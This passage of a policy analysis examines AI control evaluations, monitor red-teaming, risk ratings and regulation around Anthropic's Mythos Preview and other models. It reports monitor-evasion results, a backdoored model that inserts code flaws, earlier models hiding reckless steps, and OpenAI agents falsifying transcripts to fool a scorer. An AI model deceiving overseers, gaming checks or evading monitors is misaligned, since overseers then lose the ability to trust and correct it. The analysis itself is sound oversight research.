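If the model is bad at keeping secrets, alignment tests would probably have exposed any hidden goals, and monitors would probably expose an attack. If it is better at secrecy than it appears, the chance that it attempts an attack and the chance that it succeeds are both higher than estimated. Suppose the company puts the chance of an attempt at 1% and the chance of success at 20%, which multiply to a 0.2% chance of harm. If the true figures were 10% and 60%, the chance of harm would be 6%, thirty times as high.

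Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far. Earlier versions had sometimes taken reckless steps to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic's monitoring also found dishonesty about such steps, or attempts to make them less noticeable, in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs. The company relied most on records of real work by its own staff, where there was no test for the model to recognise.

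It also disclosed that one of its alignment audits had failed in an exercise. Researchers had trained a model to put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed this. Audits had succeeded in the three earlier exercises, and Anthropic's monitoring did detect this model's harmful behaviour.

### How far Anthropic tested its monitoring

On 10 April, three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had red-teamed the monitoring of Mythos Preview's training. The exercise had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. That component detected about 90% of the kinds of cheating tested often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. It remained effective when the model had one chance to disguise the cheating, but not when the model could revise repeatedly after seeing the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers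 repeated revision an unrealistically hard test because it does not train its models against this monitor.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the offline monitor that reviews Mythos Preview's use inside Anthropic. The exercise uncovered new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and the best attack strategy escaped detection almost completely. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses because it had no information about them and would get no feedback on its attempts. That argument is fair for this model as of April, but it would fail if details of the weaknesses leaked or a more capable model found them.

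Transcripts that a monitor flags must also pass through later stages of review. One of the two offline monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and an automatic second stage discarded 95% of those flags. Researchers then read roughly 50 transcripts a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic hid five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and four were still flagged at the end. With only five transcripts, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 38% to 96%. Anthropic did not test the whole process on attacks designed to evade it, and it had not evaluated its blocking filters against the six harms.

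Anthropic expected that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors several opportunities to catch it. In support, it calculated that even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, a model would have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. But this figure combines a 37% chance of no attack with a 26% chance of two or more. If the model attacks at all, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%, so the monitors might well get only one opportunity.

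A more serious problem was that the offline monitor did not cover training or most evaluations. Anthropic counted the lack of warning signs from earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, as evidence about Mythos Preview, but it did not yet know about the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6. That intrusion did not reveal a hidden goal, the kind of warning sign Anthropic had in mind, but it does make the lack of warning signs less reassuring.

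### The higher rating in August

Anthropic's alignment risk rating stayed at "very low" into the summer. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model and its tests. The summary had said "low", and Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

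Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument about misalignment as eight claims. One is that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is already known or appears only in particular circumstances, but only "somewhat likely" to if it is unknown and pervasive. The low overall risk rating therefore depends heavily on another claim, that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely.

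The August argument is therefore mainly about alignment. A control evaluation would assume that the model is hostile, and under that assumption Anthropic had only modest confidence in its safeguards. The company also lists as a limitation that models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

The practical effect of the higher rating is unclear. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models without intending to release them. Its staff were already using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily. A test result had a clearer effect at OpenAI, which slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

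Capability results probably influence decisions more directly because companies have written rules for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published policies. In an earlier version, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A change in rating from "very low" to "low" has no such obvious consequence.

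### Proposed standards and shared guidance

Governments have so far offered developers mostly advice. On 12 October, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which covers the practices and controls it considers most urgent. The institute argued that AI capabilities had outpaced several existing practices for managing risk, and that risks were now appearing during development. A review held only before public release would come too late for such risks.

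UK AISI wants to develop good practice with companies rather than impose requirements, and that practice could later inform formal technical standards. The institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

An international network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's main subjects: setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. Following this advice would make results easier to trust, but a company would still have to decide how much risk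 to accept.

Two papers by members of the network bear more directly on decisions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, as a control evaluation does, rather than only the model inside it. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. Few of the evaluations published in 2026 establish which results would change the next step.

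### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to addressing control evaluations. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The Act does not require control evaluations, but their results would be an obvious way to support a developer's published plan.

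SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it counts even if it harms no one. It does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exception, developers might have to report behavior that testers had instructed the model to produce.

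The exception is narrower than it may look, because a model can deceive its developer during a test of something else. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified parts of their transcripts during a capability evaluation that was not designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and not the company, or that their small trials did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the Act will have consequences well beyond the state.

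The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further than SB 53. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

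The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways nobody intended, as happened in the July incidents. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three.

### Publishing attack tasks and results

Outside evaluators and the public can judge a company's argument only if they can see the evidence, but some of it is dangerous to publish. Attack tasks that measure a model's hacking skill can also help someone train a model to hack, and published solutions may spoil the test.

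Publishing a detailed account of the attacks that a monitor missed could help a criminal or a misaligned model evade it. Anthropic omitted a fuller description of its offline monitor's weaknesses from the public version of its April report, partly to keep the information out of search results and the training data of future models.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to assess a risk report. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, which had access to some non-public material, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Readers with only the public version would have found it harder to judge this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the August report because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. This praise depends on the assumption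 that the company did not leave out the worst.

Canada's institute proposes that evaluators be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Detection and false alarm rates are generally safe to publish, since they reveal much less about how to evade a monitor than a transcript of a successful attack does. Some transcripts may also be worth publishing. Anthropic released one from its cyber incidents so that others could build on its analysis.

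Much of what remains can be shared under restricted access. Anthropic makes the redacted parts of its April report available to its technical staff and some outside reviewers, and it asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Most of the notes marking redactions cite intellectual property, and only one cites public safety. The reviewers' check matters because a company might be tempted to call an embarrassing detail commercially sensitive, and the public would have no way to tell.

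The value of a review depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has had the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. This is better than leaving both decisions to management, though the trust is still part of the company's governance.

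### Whether good results could justify a bad deployment

Control evaluations may make it easier for a company to deploy a model it should not use at all. Without them, a company that suspects a model is misaligned would have to fix it or hold it back. If its safeguards pass a control evaluation, the company can argue that the model is safe to use anyway. It then has less reason to find out what is wrong with the model, and commercial pressure will push it to interpret the result generously.

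The worry extends beyond control evaluations. In November 2026, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement attacking Anthropic's "safety" branding before its planned public sale of shares. The signatories object to the company's race to build self-improving AI and do not address particular tests, but a reassuring risk report could contribute to that branding.

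A company may also sincerely believe that a safeguard is working when it isn't. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. Testing how well a filter works would not reveal that someone had failed to switch it on.

Defenders of control evaluations can reply that companies will deploy these models anyway. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily when the April report came out, and the company has acknowledged not knowing how much risk the model posed when staff began using it. Without tests, Anthropic would have had no more reason to hold the model back and would have known less about its monitors. Bad results can also lead a company to add safeguards or limit access.

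This reply is strongest for a company that would have deployed the model whatever the tests found, and weaker for an undecided company, because a good result might lead it to deploy. Whether testing restrains an undecided company depends largely on whether it said beforehand which results would stop deployment. The public version of Anthropic's April report sets no minimum detection rate for its monitors, so readers cannot tell how bad the results would have had to be to stop deployment.

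A single approval before release also gives too much weight to tests that may soon be out of date. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it deployed Mythos Preview widely to its own staff, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use. They still consider testing before deployment necessary, but want control to depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A good test result would then allow limited access for a limited period, and the company would need new evidence to justify any extension.
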